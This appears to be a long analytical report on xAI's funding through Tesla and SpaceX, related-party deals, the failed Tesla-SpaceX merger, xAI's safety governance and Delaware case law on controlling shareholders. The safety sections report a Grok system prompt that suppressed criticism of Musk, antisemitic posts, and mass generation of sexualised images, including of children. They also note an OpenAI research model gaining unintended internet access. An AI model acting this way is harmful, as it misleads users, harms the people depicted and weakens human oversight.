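The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI as part of a $5 billion share sale. SpaceX was then a private company and did not have to publish the terms. The investment is also hard to find in SpaceX's later accounts, because payments within a group cancel out when its results are combined. SpaceX has restated its past results to include xAI and X, since it treats both mergers as deals between companies under common control.

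### Tesla's vote and its $2 billion

Musk had more difficulty getting money from Tesla, because its shares trade publicly and he has only about a fifth of the votes. In November 2025 its shareholders voted on a nonbinding proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI. Occhino reports about 1.06 billion shares in favour, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstaining. The proposal won 54% of the votes for or against it, but Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so its support fell to 43% and it failed.

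Votes for the proposal exceeded votes against it by about 144 million shares, or roughly 4% of Tesla's stock. Musk holds several times that many shares, so if he voted for the proposal, the other shareholders cast more votes against it than for it.

The vote did not bind Tesla's directors, and on 16 January 2026 Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of preferred shares in xAI. Under the policy described in Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, the audit committee must review any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, senior officer or large shareholder has a material interest. The committee considers, among other things, whether Tesla is getting terms as good as an unrelated party would offer, and it can reject the transaction.

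In April 2026 the committee's members were Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. Tesla's board classified all four as independent. It also disclosed that Gebbia, Hartung and Murdoch, or funds connected to them, had minority investments in companies with ties to other Tesla directors or to Tesla. The board concluded that none of these investments was large enough to affect the three directors' judgment. It did not name the companies, so shareholders cannot tell from the filing whether any belonged to Musk.

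### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI 17 days after Tesla signed its agreement. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites sources who said the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. At those valuations, xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. The Deep Dive (2026) reported that shareholders got 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some xAI executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead.

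Musk's conflict of interest mattered most in setting that ratio. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion, and SpaceX's earlier shareholders would have held an 80% stake worth $920 billion. They would have lost $80 billion to xAI's shareholders. As in any case of tunneling, whether Musk gained or lost from a wrong price depended on which company he owned a larger share of.

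SpaceX and xAI each had their own law firm for their merger, according to *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026). Separate lawyers can improve the terms and the paperwork, but they cannot reject a deal on a client's behalf.

Tesla's investment provides some evidence about the price. The merger agreement converted Tesla's right to xAI shares into a right to SpaceX shares, and Tesla completed the purchase on 12 March 2026. It received 18.99 million Class A shares (adjusted for a later five-for-one split), less than 1% of the class. Those figures imply that Tesla paid $75.46 per xAI share, the same as the cash price in the merger. Outside investors had bought into the same xAI funding round, so Musk was not the only one who thought xAI was worth roughly this much.

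The exchange was initially profitable for Tesla, whose SpaceX shares were worth about $2.56 billion at the June offering price of $135, 28% more than it had paid. But Tesla's shareholders had voted on investing in an AI lab, and their company ended up with a small, low-vote stake in a rocket company that owned the lab. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the US competition filings list Musk as the person from whom Tesla acquired the stake. Such filings name whoever ultimately controls a company.

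Some shareholders thought SpaceX had told them too little about the merger. Four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that the offering documents did not mention the departure of many xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

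### SpaceX takes on the debts and leases

A group of banks then gave SpaceX a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to cover a company until it raises longer-term money. SpaceX used it to pay off $17.5 billion of high-interest debt inherited from X and xAI, which cut annual interest costs roughly in half, to about $900 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*.

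Debt from the Twitter purchase had passed from X to xAI and then to SpaceX. The loan terms could require SpaceX to repay the banks out of the money it raised from public investors. The group paid less interest because the banks were now lending against SpaceX's rockets and satellites, whereas earlier lenders to X and xAI had relied on much weaker businesses.

The largest commitment to an insider's company is a set of three equipment leases with Valor Equity Partners, whose founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary, which must pay about $20.2 billion over the life of the agreements ($6.986 billion, $6.633 billion and $6.587 billion). That is five times what SpaceX and Tesla together invested in xAI's shares. SpaceX's subsidiaries paid $885 million of the total in 2025 and $1.917 billion in the first four months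 of 2026.

SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees these payments. xAI is a legally separate company, so a creditor it failed to pay would normally have no claim on SpaceX's other businesses. A guarantee from SpaceX itself would give Valor such a claim.

Gracias therefore has a duty to SpaceX's shareholders while his own firm, Valor, collects rent from SpaceX's subsidiary. The rent may still be fair, since Valor provides expensive chips that xAI would otherwise have to buy itself, and an unrelated leasing company would also want a guarantee. But Gracias is poorly placed to question whether xAI needs so much computing power, and the lease payments give the rest of the board a reason to keep the chips in use.

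### Purchases from Tesla, and who reviews them

Money also flows from xAI to Tesla. xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026, according to SpaceX. Most of this was for Megapacks, large batteries that store power for sites such as data centres. Tesla reported a lower figure for 2025, $430.1 million of revenue from xAI. The companies may have counted some orders in different years, since SpaceX warns that it can incur a cost in one year and pay it in another.

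The trade has kept growing. TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026) reported that Tesla sold SpaceX $626 million of Megapacks in the first nine months of 2026. Tesla buys much less in return. It paid xAI about $2 million in 2025, and X about $4 million for advertising. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of the revenue of xAI's parent company came from Musk's other businesses, but Tesla's payments can account for little of that.

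SpaceX adopted a written policy for reviewing such deals when it went public. Its audit committee approves or rejects transactions above $120,000 with directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a share class, and their families and affiliates. A committee member with an interest in a deal cannot discuss or vote on it. Some kinds of transaction, including executives' pay, are approved in advance. The policy directs the committee to weigh the relevant facts and circumstances, whereas Tesla's specifically mentions the terms an outsider would get.

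The policy came too late for the most important deals, because both mergers had closed and the Valor leases were in place by the time SpaceX listed. The committee can review new leases or a new contract with Tesla, but Musk, as SpaceX's controller, can replace most of the board its members sit on. One member, Roelof Botha, joined the board and the committee on 16 June 2026. *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board* (Gibson, 2026) described him as both an independent director and a long-time ally of Musk.

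### Selling computing power to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX found a large source of AI revenue outside Musk's companies. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated a total of nearly $45 billion from those terms. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's revenue in 2025.

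The capacity comes from xAI's data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage of the offering document in which SpaceX said it was also training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II. xAI's sites therefore serve both its own research and a competitor's.

Musk is on only one side of this contract, so its price is better evidence of what xAI's equipment is worth than the price of any deal with Tesla or Valor. But either party can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so the income is less secure than the headline figure suggests. At the full rate, SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any one time. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would again have to cover much more of xAI's costs from its other businesses or from investors.

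### The business case for the deals

Musk has presented the SpaceX merger as a way to build an AI business that controls every stage of its work. According to The Deep Dive, he describes the combined company as having AI models, rockets, satellite internet and a social network that distributes information in real time. Berg reported that the immediate aim was to launch data centres into space. Without the merger, xAI would have had to buy those launches, and SpaceX would have had no AI lab to use the computing power.

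The financial argument for joining xAI to SpaceX does not depend on space. IFR pointed out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta can pay for AI research out of very profitable businesses, while xAI was burning about $1 billion a month. IFR put SpaceX's annual profit at about $8 billion. Joining SpaceX gave xAI the kind of financial support that Google's researchers already had. The mergers also let X's investors exchange shares in a heavily indebted company for shares in a fast-growing one.

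This is a reasonable defence, and some results support it. SpaceX cut the group's interest bill, Tesla's investment rose in value, and a competitor was willing to pay for xAI's data centres. Tesla and SpaceX have also shared technology and staff for years and are jointly building Terafab, a chip plant in Texas, so some of their dealings would make sense even if the companies had separate owners.

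Unlike Google's shareholders, who knew they owned a company with an AI lab, SpaceX's early investors had bought into a rocket company. Most of them could not have stopped Musk from adding a lab with a $6.4 billion annual loss. The deals may have made them richer, but that does not show that anyone other than Musk could have prevented a bad outcome.

### How other labs raise money

OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on a few large companies, but no one person controls both the funder and the lab. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025 and held roughly 27% of it after a reorganisation that October. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.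 Some of the money in these deals also returns to the investor. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that cloud companies had required labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's own services. But funder and lab bargain through separate boards, and each can look for another partner. Funders can still put pressure on a lab. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft could not overrule the board, but Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff helped bring him back within days.

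### The failed merger of Tesla and SpaceX

A merger with Tesla would have combined nearly all the companies in Musk's group that fund or supply xAI. It would also have ended Tesla's position as the only large business in the group where Musk lacks a majority of the votes.

Speculation about a merger began well before the companies confirmed their talks. In August 2026 Musk denied a report that Tesla's advisers had discussed separating its Chinese business to make way for a deal, according to CBT News' *Elon Musk denies reports Tesla to split off China business*. Donald Harrison, an Alphabet executive, also left SpaceX's board after 11 years amid reports of the talks. He had no disagreement with SpaceX, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026), but his departure removed a director whose main employer was not one of Musk's companies.

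On 20 October, Musk told investors that Tesla and SpaceX had formed special committees to consider a merger. He said he could not take part because he was a "conflicted party", but he also said he liked the idea, which let the committees know what he wanted despite his recusal. The Korea Times' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026) reports that some of the people working on the deal feared his comments would attract scrutiny from shareholders and cause delays.

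The companies described the committees' tasks differently. SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, while Tesla's was to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Five directors ran the talks:

- **For SpaceX:** Botha, formerly head of the venture capital firm Sequoia, and Randy Glein, a co-founder of the investment firm DFJ Growth.
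- **For Tesla:** Denholm, Hartung and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson.

The Financial Times reported that the companies had found no direct financial conflict among the five directors, but that all five had long-standing ties to Musk. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the report in *SpaceX与特斯拉合并谈判由五名董事牵头，估值与换股比例成关键* (2026). Tesla's committee hired Evercore, and SpaceX's hired Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which had also managed SpaceX's share offering.

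Tesla's committee had particular reasons to be careful. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson had designed Musk's 2025 pay plan, and critics said their own unusually high pay made it hard for them to oppose him. Denholm rejected this in an interview that Tesla filed with the SEC, calling the board "very active, very independent". Tesla's directors also knew that shareholders might sue over a bad price, after years of litigation over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired.

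A deal would have needed 1.98 billion votes, more than half of all Tesla's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). This rule is demanding because shares that do not vote count against the deal, but it would not have required a majority of the shareholders who had no conflict of interest. If Musk had voted his 20% in favour, holders of about three-eighths of the remaining shares could have completed the majority.

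The merger never reached a vote. On 7 December, Tesla and SpaceX disclosed that the committees had failed to agree and had disbanded. ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026) quotes Tesla's filing, which cited "valuation" among the unsettled terms, and SpaceX's, which cited "price and other terms". Tesla's shares fell 12% that day, cutting its market value by more than $190 billion, while SpaceX's hardly moved.

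### What the committees' refusal proves

Shawn Campbell, an adviser at Camelthorn Investments, said in a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times that the outcome showed the independent directors "exercising proper governance". Camelthorn owns shares in both companies. Every committee member had ties to Musk, but the committees still let a deal he had publicly favoured fail.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, said Tesla's committee could reject the proposal from SpaceX, which Musk controls, because he does not have a controlling stake in Tesla. On this view, the rejection had more to do with Musk holding only 20% of Tesla's votes than with the courage of independent directors in general. SpaceX's two negotiators worked at a company where Musk can remove most of the board, and the filings do not show which side refused the other's price.

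It is also unclear whether anyone defied Musk. His shareholdings and his Tesla pay package gave him conflicting interests in the merger price. A committee could have disappointed him by refusing the merger, but nobody outside the talks knows which terms he would have accepted. Falling AI share prices and the difficulty of combining a Pentagon contractor with a company that has a large factory in Shanghai may also have contributed to the breakdown. Luria added that it could be a negotiating tactic.

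Eleven months earlier, after the failed shareholder vote, Tesla's board had accepted a much smaller deal, a $2 billion investment in xAI. The two decisions are compatible because a small investment on the same terms as outside investors is easy to defend in court, while a merger at a disputed price exposes directors to very large claims. But xAI needed the money more than the merger, and Tesla's independent directors did not stop the company from funding Musk's AI business.

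The special committees had to decide what Tesla was worth to SpaceX and on what terms to merge, so neither decision shows how these directors would handle a dangerous model. They could have approved a merger that gave xAI far more money for risky research if the price was fair. No one asked them whether xAI had tested Grok properly or should delay a release, and their authority ended with the talks. xAI remained a subsidiary of SpaceX, and its leases, guarantee and access to SpaceX's cash did not change.

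## How founder control and shared funding affect safety decisions

Founder control could make an AI lab less careful. The lab might release a model without proper tests because the founder ordered the release, or because a sister company would keep funding the lab whatever happened. But it might also do so because a rival was about to launch, in which case any owner would have done the same. These cases look identical from outside, so distinguishing them requires evidence about how the lab made the decision.

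### Five routes from control to a safety decision

| Route | How it would work | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling staff | The founder rejects a safety recommendation, or dismisses the people who make it | A written recommendation and an order from the founder reversing it |
| Money from sister companies | The founder's other companies fund the lab, so it need not satisfy outside investors | An investor who asked for a safeguard, and a lab that took the group's money instead |
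| Products that depend on the model | X, Tesla's cars and Tesla's robots use the model, so a delay costs the whole group | A release date that held because another product was waiting |
| Pay | The founder earns more for speed or scale | A pay target that a delay would have put at risk |
| Divided attention | One person runs too many companies to follow test results | Warnings that reached the founder and went unanswered |

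xAI's internal emails, minutes and test reports would settle most questions about how founder control and shared funding affect its safety decisions, but few of these records are public. The available evidence consists of xAI's own documents, Musk's public statements, lawsuits whose claims no court has tested, and news reports that rely heavily on anonymous former employees.

### The antisemitic posts and the launch of Grok 4

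In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a recent hire and wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point", according to Fortune (2025). If so, the fault lay in xAI's procedures, which let one employee change a public chatbot's instructions in the founder's favour without a reviewer stopping it.

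A much worse failure followed on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". X took the chatbot offline and changed its instructions. xAI later apologised and blamed an update that was live for about 16 hours and had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by X users. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them.

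Musk had publicly set the general direction. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* noted that he had at times intervened to make the chatbot "less woke". The new instruction served that aim, so he probably wanted a change of this kind, but no public document shows that he wrote or approved this one.

xAI launched Grok 4 the next day without a safety report. Its first official safety policy, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August, six weeks after customers had started using the model. Musk presented the launch himself, so he knew the model was going out. It is not public whether anyone told him the safety documents were missing, or advised him to wait for them.

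Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok, says xAI fired him for objecting to its neglect of safety. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, days before SpaceX listed its shares. According to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly and feared Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After the July posts, he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias. He left in September 2025, a month after xAI's new policy promised to let employees report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026). If he can prove who dismissed him and why, the case would be the most direct evidence yet that xAI's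 management removed a critic.

### The sexualised images

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, used documents and interviews with about half a dozen former employees to report how xAI came to allow sexual images. In spring 2025, it reported, xAI asked employees who shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other offensive material. Orain (2026), summarising the investigation, reported that safety teams at X had warned that the AI tools could produce sexual images of celebrities or children. Former employees said xAI's own safety team had two or three people, when OpenAI had dozens.

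In December 2025 xAI let all Grok users generate and edit images. Users soon asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

xAI tightened the tool in stages as the pressure grew. It first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. In mid-January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing on X, according to Delouya, in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. Musk announced that X would block such edits in places where the law prohibits them, but the separate Grok Imagine app went on producing explicit images, PBS reported that week. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had announced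 temporary bans.

Several insiders trace the loose safeguards to Musk. Dodds, writing in The Independent about the Post's findings, described Musk pushing relentlessly to make the chatbot more sexual because it was unpopular. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he regarded safety as censorship. These sources are anonymous, and some may be the same people talking to different outlets.

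The instructions that xAI published are firmer evidence because they don't depend on a former employee's memory. Virginia's lawsuit quotes them as telling Grok to "assume good intent" and saying that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). Virginia also argues that most major developers had built their products to refuse such requests. The instructions show that xAI chose permissive settings, but not who chose them.

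xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool and that it reports offenders to the police. In July 2026 it sued one user for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. Users did commit these acts, but that is compatible with the former employees' account, in which staff had predicted the misuse and xAI released the tool anyway.

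On this evidence, xAI's managers very probably heard warnings and went ahead, and Musk probably set the direction they followed. Nobody has published a specific recommendation that he read and rejected.

### What regulators did

Regulators quickly made demands of xAI but were slower to enforce them. California's attorney general ordered the company to stop in January 2026. More than 25 other attorneys general joined a letter asking how xAI would prevent such images, delete existing ones and let X's users refuse to have their pictures edited, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. Baltimore sued in March. Oregon and New Mexico had both signed the letter, but Oregon did not sue until 23 November, when Virginia also sued, and New Mexico did not sue until 1 December.

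New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies, and accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings from employees, testers and users, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). If the state's lawyers obtain xAI's internal messages, the public may learn which warnings reached Musk.

The fines may be too small to change Musk's decisions. New Mexico is asking for $5,000 per wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), and alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of people in the state. If a court counted each image as a wilful violation, the fines for a hundred images would total $500,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the defendants to give up their profits. Even so, the total may be small compared with the $1.25 billion that Anthropic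 alone pays SpaceX each month for computing.

The European Commission was still investigating Grok in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle argues that the case will show whether Europe needs new rules or only has to enforce the ones it has. Ireland's data protection regulator got a faster result with a narrower request in November, when it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

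### Safety staff and the risk framework

Three people who led safety work at xAI left shortly before the image scandal: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety in the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who worked on Grok's personality and behaviour. None of them publicly gave a reason, according to Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*. The co-founder Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety, left in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that at least six researchers and another co-founder left in the same few weeks. The safety staff may therefore have had the same reasons for leaving as the others.

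After a former employee called safety a "dead org" at xAI, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Making everyone responsible has some merit, since engineers may stop thinking about danger when a separate department does it for them. But an engineer who finds a problem still needs someone with the authority to delay the launch. And if a lab has only two or three safety specialists, its founder will rarely have to overrule anyone, because few people are in a position to object.

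xAI has also made its written policy harder to check. The August 2025 version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- **Weapons:** the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- **Honesty:** it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

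The second condition was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. Neither condition covered sexual images.

xAI kept both numbers when it revised the policy in December 2025 to comply with a new Californian law. It gave its "risk owners" the job of auditing whether staff followed the policy. It also wrote that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks that a particular test had identified.

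In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI removed the numerical limits and the names of the tests. The new policy is broader and in some ways stricter. It now also covers the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and calls for a safety margin when xAI judges whether a model's risks are acceptable. But it sets no fixed limit for checking that judgment. If Grok had answered 1 in 10 restricted questions, an employee could have used the old limit to show that the model had failed, whereas the new policy is satisfied if the founder finds that result acceptable.

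### Testing the routes

The image scandal is the strongest evidence for the first route, in which the founder overrules staff. Former employees say that there were warnings, that the release went ahead despite them, and that Musk applied pressure. Kim's lawsuit also alleges a dismissal.

The timing of xAI's funding fits the second route but does not prove it. Tesla agreed to invest in the same week that xAI restricted image editing, and SpaceX bought the lab less than three weeks later. The scandal evidently did not deter either company, or the outside investors who joined the same funding round as Tesla. If those investors were not asking xAI to be more cautious, money from Musk's other companies did not free it from pressure to do so. The route could matter more now that xAI belongs to SpaceX and no longer has to raise its own money.

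Musk has also spread Grok quickly through his other products. On 10 July 2025, two days after the antisemitic posts, he announced that Grok would arrive in Tesla's cars within a week. The announcement shows that he was willing to expand Grok's use immediately after a serious failure, but it doesn't show that Tesla's schedule caused any shortcuts. X has a more direct role in safety. In its December 2025 framework, xAI described public conversations with Grok on X as a way to find risks faster, though this method finds problems only after the public has encountered them. Few labs own a social network they could use this way.

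A large group also has more to lose from a scandal. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X along with xAI, so a reckless release can now cause legal trouble for the company that makes most of the group's money. This gives Musk a reason for caution that he did not have when xAI was a separate company.

Musk's pay plans at Tesla and SpaceX give him reasons to hurry, but no public evidence connects either plan to a decision about Grok. Tesla's 2025 plan rewards him for raising the company's market value to as much as $8.5 trillion and for meeting targets that include a million robots and a million robotaxis. SpaceX has also tied many of his shares to the company's performance.

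Musk's divided attention is a poor explanation for the image scandal. He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, and he also runs Tesla. But two employees said he began pushing to make Grok more popular after he left his government post in May 2025, according to Heise's *Media report*. By their account, the pressure on staff grew when he had more time for xAI. The waiver complicates their account, because xAI sent it to staff a few weeks before he left that post.

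### How xAI compares with other labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the scores don't reflect xAI's latest framework. The table shows the five American labs' scores, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

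| Lab | Who holds most of the votes | Score | Grade | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No individual | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | No individual | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.65 | F | D |

xAI had been fourth of eight companies in the previous index, according to Fortune (2025), and fell to seventh of nine. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a failed threshold to a decision about release. It received an F for current harms, governance and existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very advanced AI.

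The two labs without a controlling founder scored highest, but this is only weak evidence against founder control. If ownership made no difference and the five labs were ranked at random, those two would still take the first two places one time in ten. The score also partly measures ownership, because company structure is one of the governance indicators, but averaging the published grades for the other five areas leaves the labs in the same order.

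Other causes of the difference in scores are harder to control for. People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and Google had a large research organisation long before xAI existed. Companies that publish more also tend to score better. xAI was the only one of the five American labs that did not answer the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

Scores also vary widely among the founder-controlled labs. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI, a bigger gap than the 1.14 points between the average founder-controlled lab and the average of the other two. Zuckerberg and Musk both kept control of their labs, but Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell, so something other than the controller's identity must have changed. Between the two indexes, safety staff left xAI, SpaceX bought the lab and the image scandal broke. The institute also added an indicator for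 how companies handle serious incidents. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no connection to Musk, scored even lower than xAI.

Some weaknesses appear under every kind of ownership. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some of them cited competitors. The institute also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. A chief executive can overrule safety staff without holding a majority of the votes, so founder control matters only if the board then tries to step in.

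Five labs are too few to show that ownership causes any of these differences. But the scores are consistent with the more limited claim that founder control makes a lab's safety depend on who the founder is.

### OpenAI's pauses and the case for a secure founder

OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

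xAI's best-known stops came later in a product's life. It took Grok offline in July 2025 and restricted image editing in January 2026, each time after a public outcry over something that users had already seen. OpenAI was stopping work on models that it had not released. The comparison may flatter OpenAI, because xAI could have paused training without telling anyone. OpenAI's pauses were also short, and the one in September followed a failure that had already happened.

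The opposite view is that a founder like Musk is better placed to order a long pause. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned, so at that rate a two-week pause would cost around $500 million. A lab that needs new funding every few months might worry that investors would see a pause as a sign of trouble. Musk's job is safe whatever investors think, and SpaceX's satellite business could cover the cost. Money from sister companies can free a lab from investors who want speed as well as from those who want caution. Since outside investors were willing to fund xAI during the image scandal, those who want speed may be more common.

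A founder with secure control could also pause development before competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. An ordinary chief executive would find it hard to defend stopping alone for six months, but Musk could do it without anyone's approval if he were willing to bear the loss.

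Musk also supported a pause of that length in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked every AI lab to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. xAI gives the same month as its founding date.

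## How Delaware courts review deals with a controlling shareholder

Tesla shareholders have twice taken Elon Musk to trial over deals in which he had a personal interest. The deals were Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company he chaired, and his 2018 pay plan. Tesla was then a Delaware corporation, so both trials took place in the state's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides company disputes without a jury.

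The judge asks whether the company has a controller and whether that controller had a conflict of interest in the deal. The answers determine how strictly the court reviews the deal and which side has to prove its case. If the shareholders win, the court must still choose a remedy, and that choice decided the outcome of the case about Musk's pay.

### Who counts as a controller

A shareholder with most of the votes always counts as a controller. For smaller holders, Delaware judges traditionally looked at how the shareholder behaved. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the French company Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems, an American maker of telephone equipment. An Alcatel representative on Lynch's board told the other directors that they had to do what a 43% owner wanted, and they gave way. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Alcatel controlled Lynch.

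Judges later accepted that a person could control one deal without controlling the rest of the company's business. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, the ruling on Musk's pay, McCormick (2024) listed the kinds of evidence that count: the size of the stake, any right to choose directors, charter rules that magnify a minority holding, and high standing as founder, chief executive or chair. One of these would rarely be enough to show control, but several together could be.

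### When a controller has a conflict

Controllers can make most business decisions without having to prove that those decisions were fair. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), Sinclair owned about 97% of Sinven, an oil company operating in Venezuela, and had it pay out $108 million in dividends over seven years. The dividends exceeded Sinven's earnings by $38 million and came when Sinclair needed cash. A minority shareholder sued, but the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because every Sinven shareholder had received the same dividend per share.

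The same shareholder won a claim about a contract. Sinven had agreed to sell oil to another Sinclair subsidiary, which paid late and bought less than it had promised. Sinclair did not let Sinven enforce the agreement. Because Sinclair gained at the expense of Sinven's minority shareholders, it had to prove that its conduct was fair, and it could not.

### What entire fairness requires

*Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) set out the test for deals with a controlling shareholder. Signal, which owned 50.5% of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to write a report concluding that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. UOP's other directors never saw the report. The $3 difference was worth about $17 million to the minority shareholders.

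The court held that Signal had to show both fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers who started the deal, who set its timing, how the two sides negotiated, and what the directors and shareholders knew when they approved it. Fair price covers everything that affects the company's value. A judge weighs the two together. UOP's minority shareholders had voted for the buyout, but their vote did not help Signal because they did not know about the report. The court added that the case might have gone differently if UOP had appointed independent directors to bargain with Signal.

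### Special committees and minority votes

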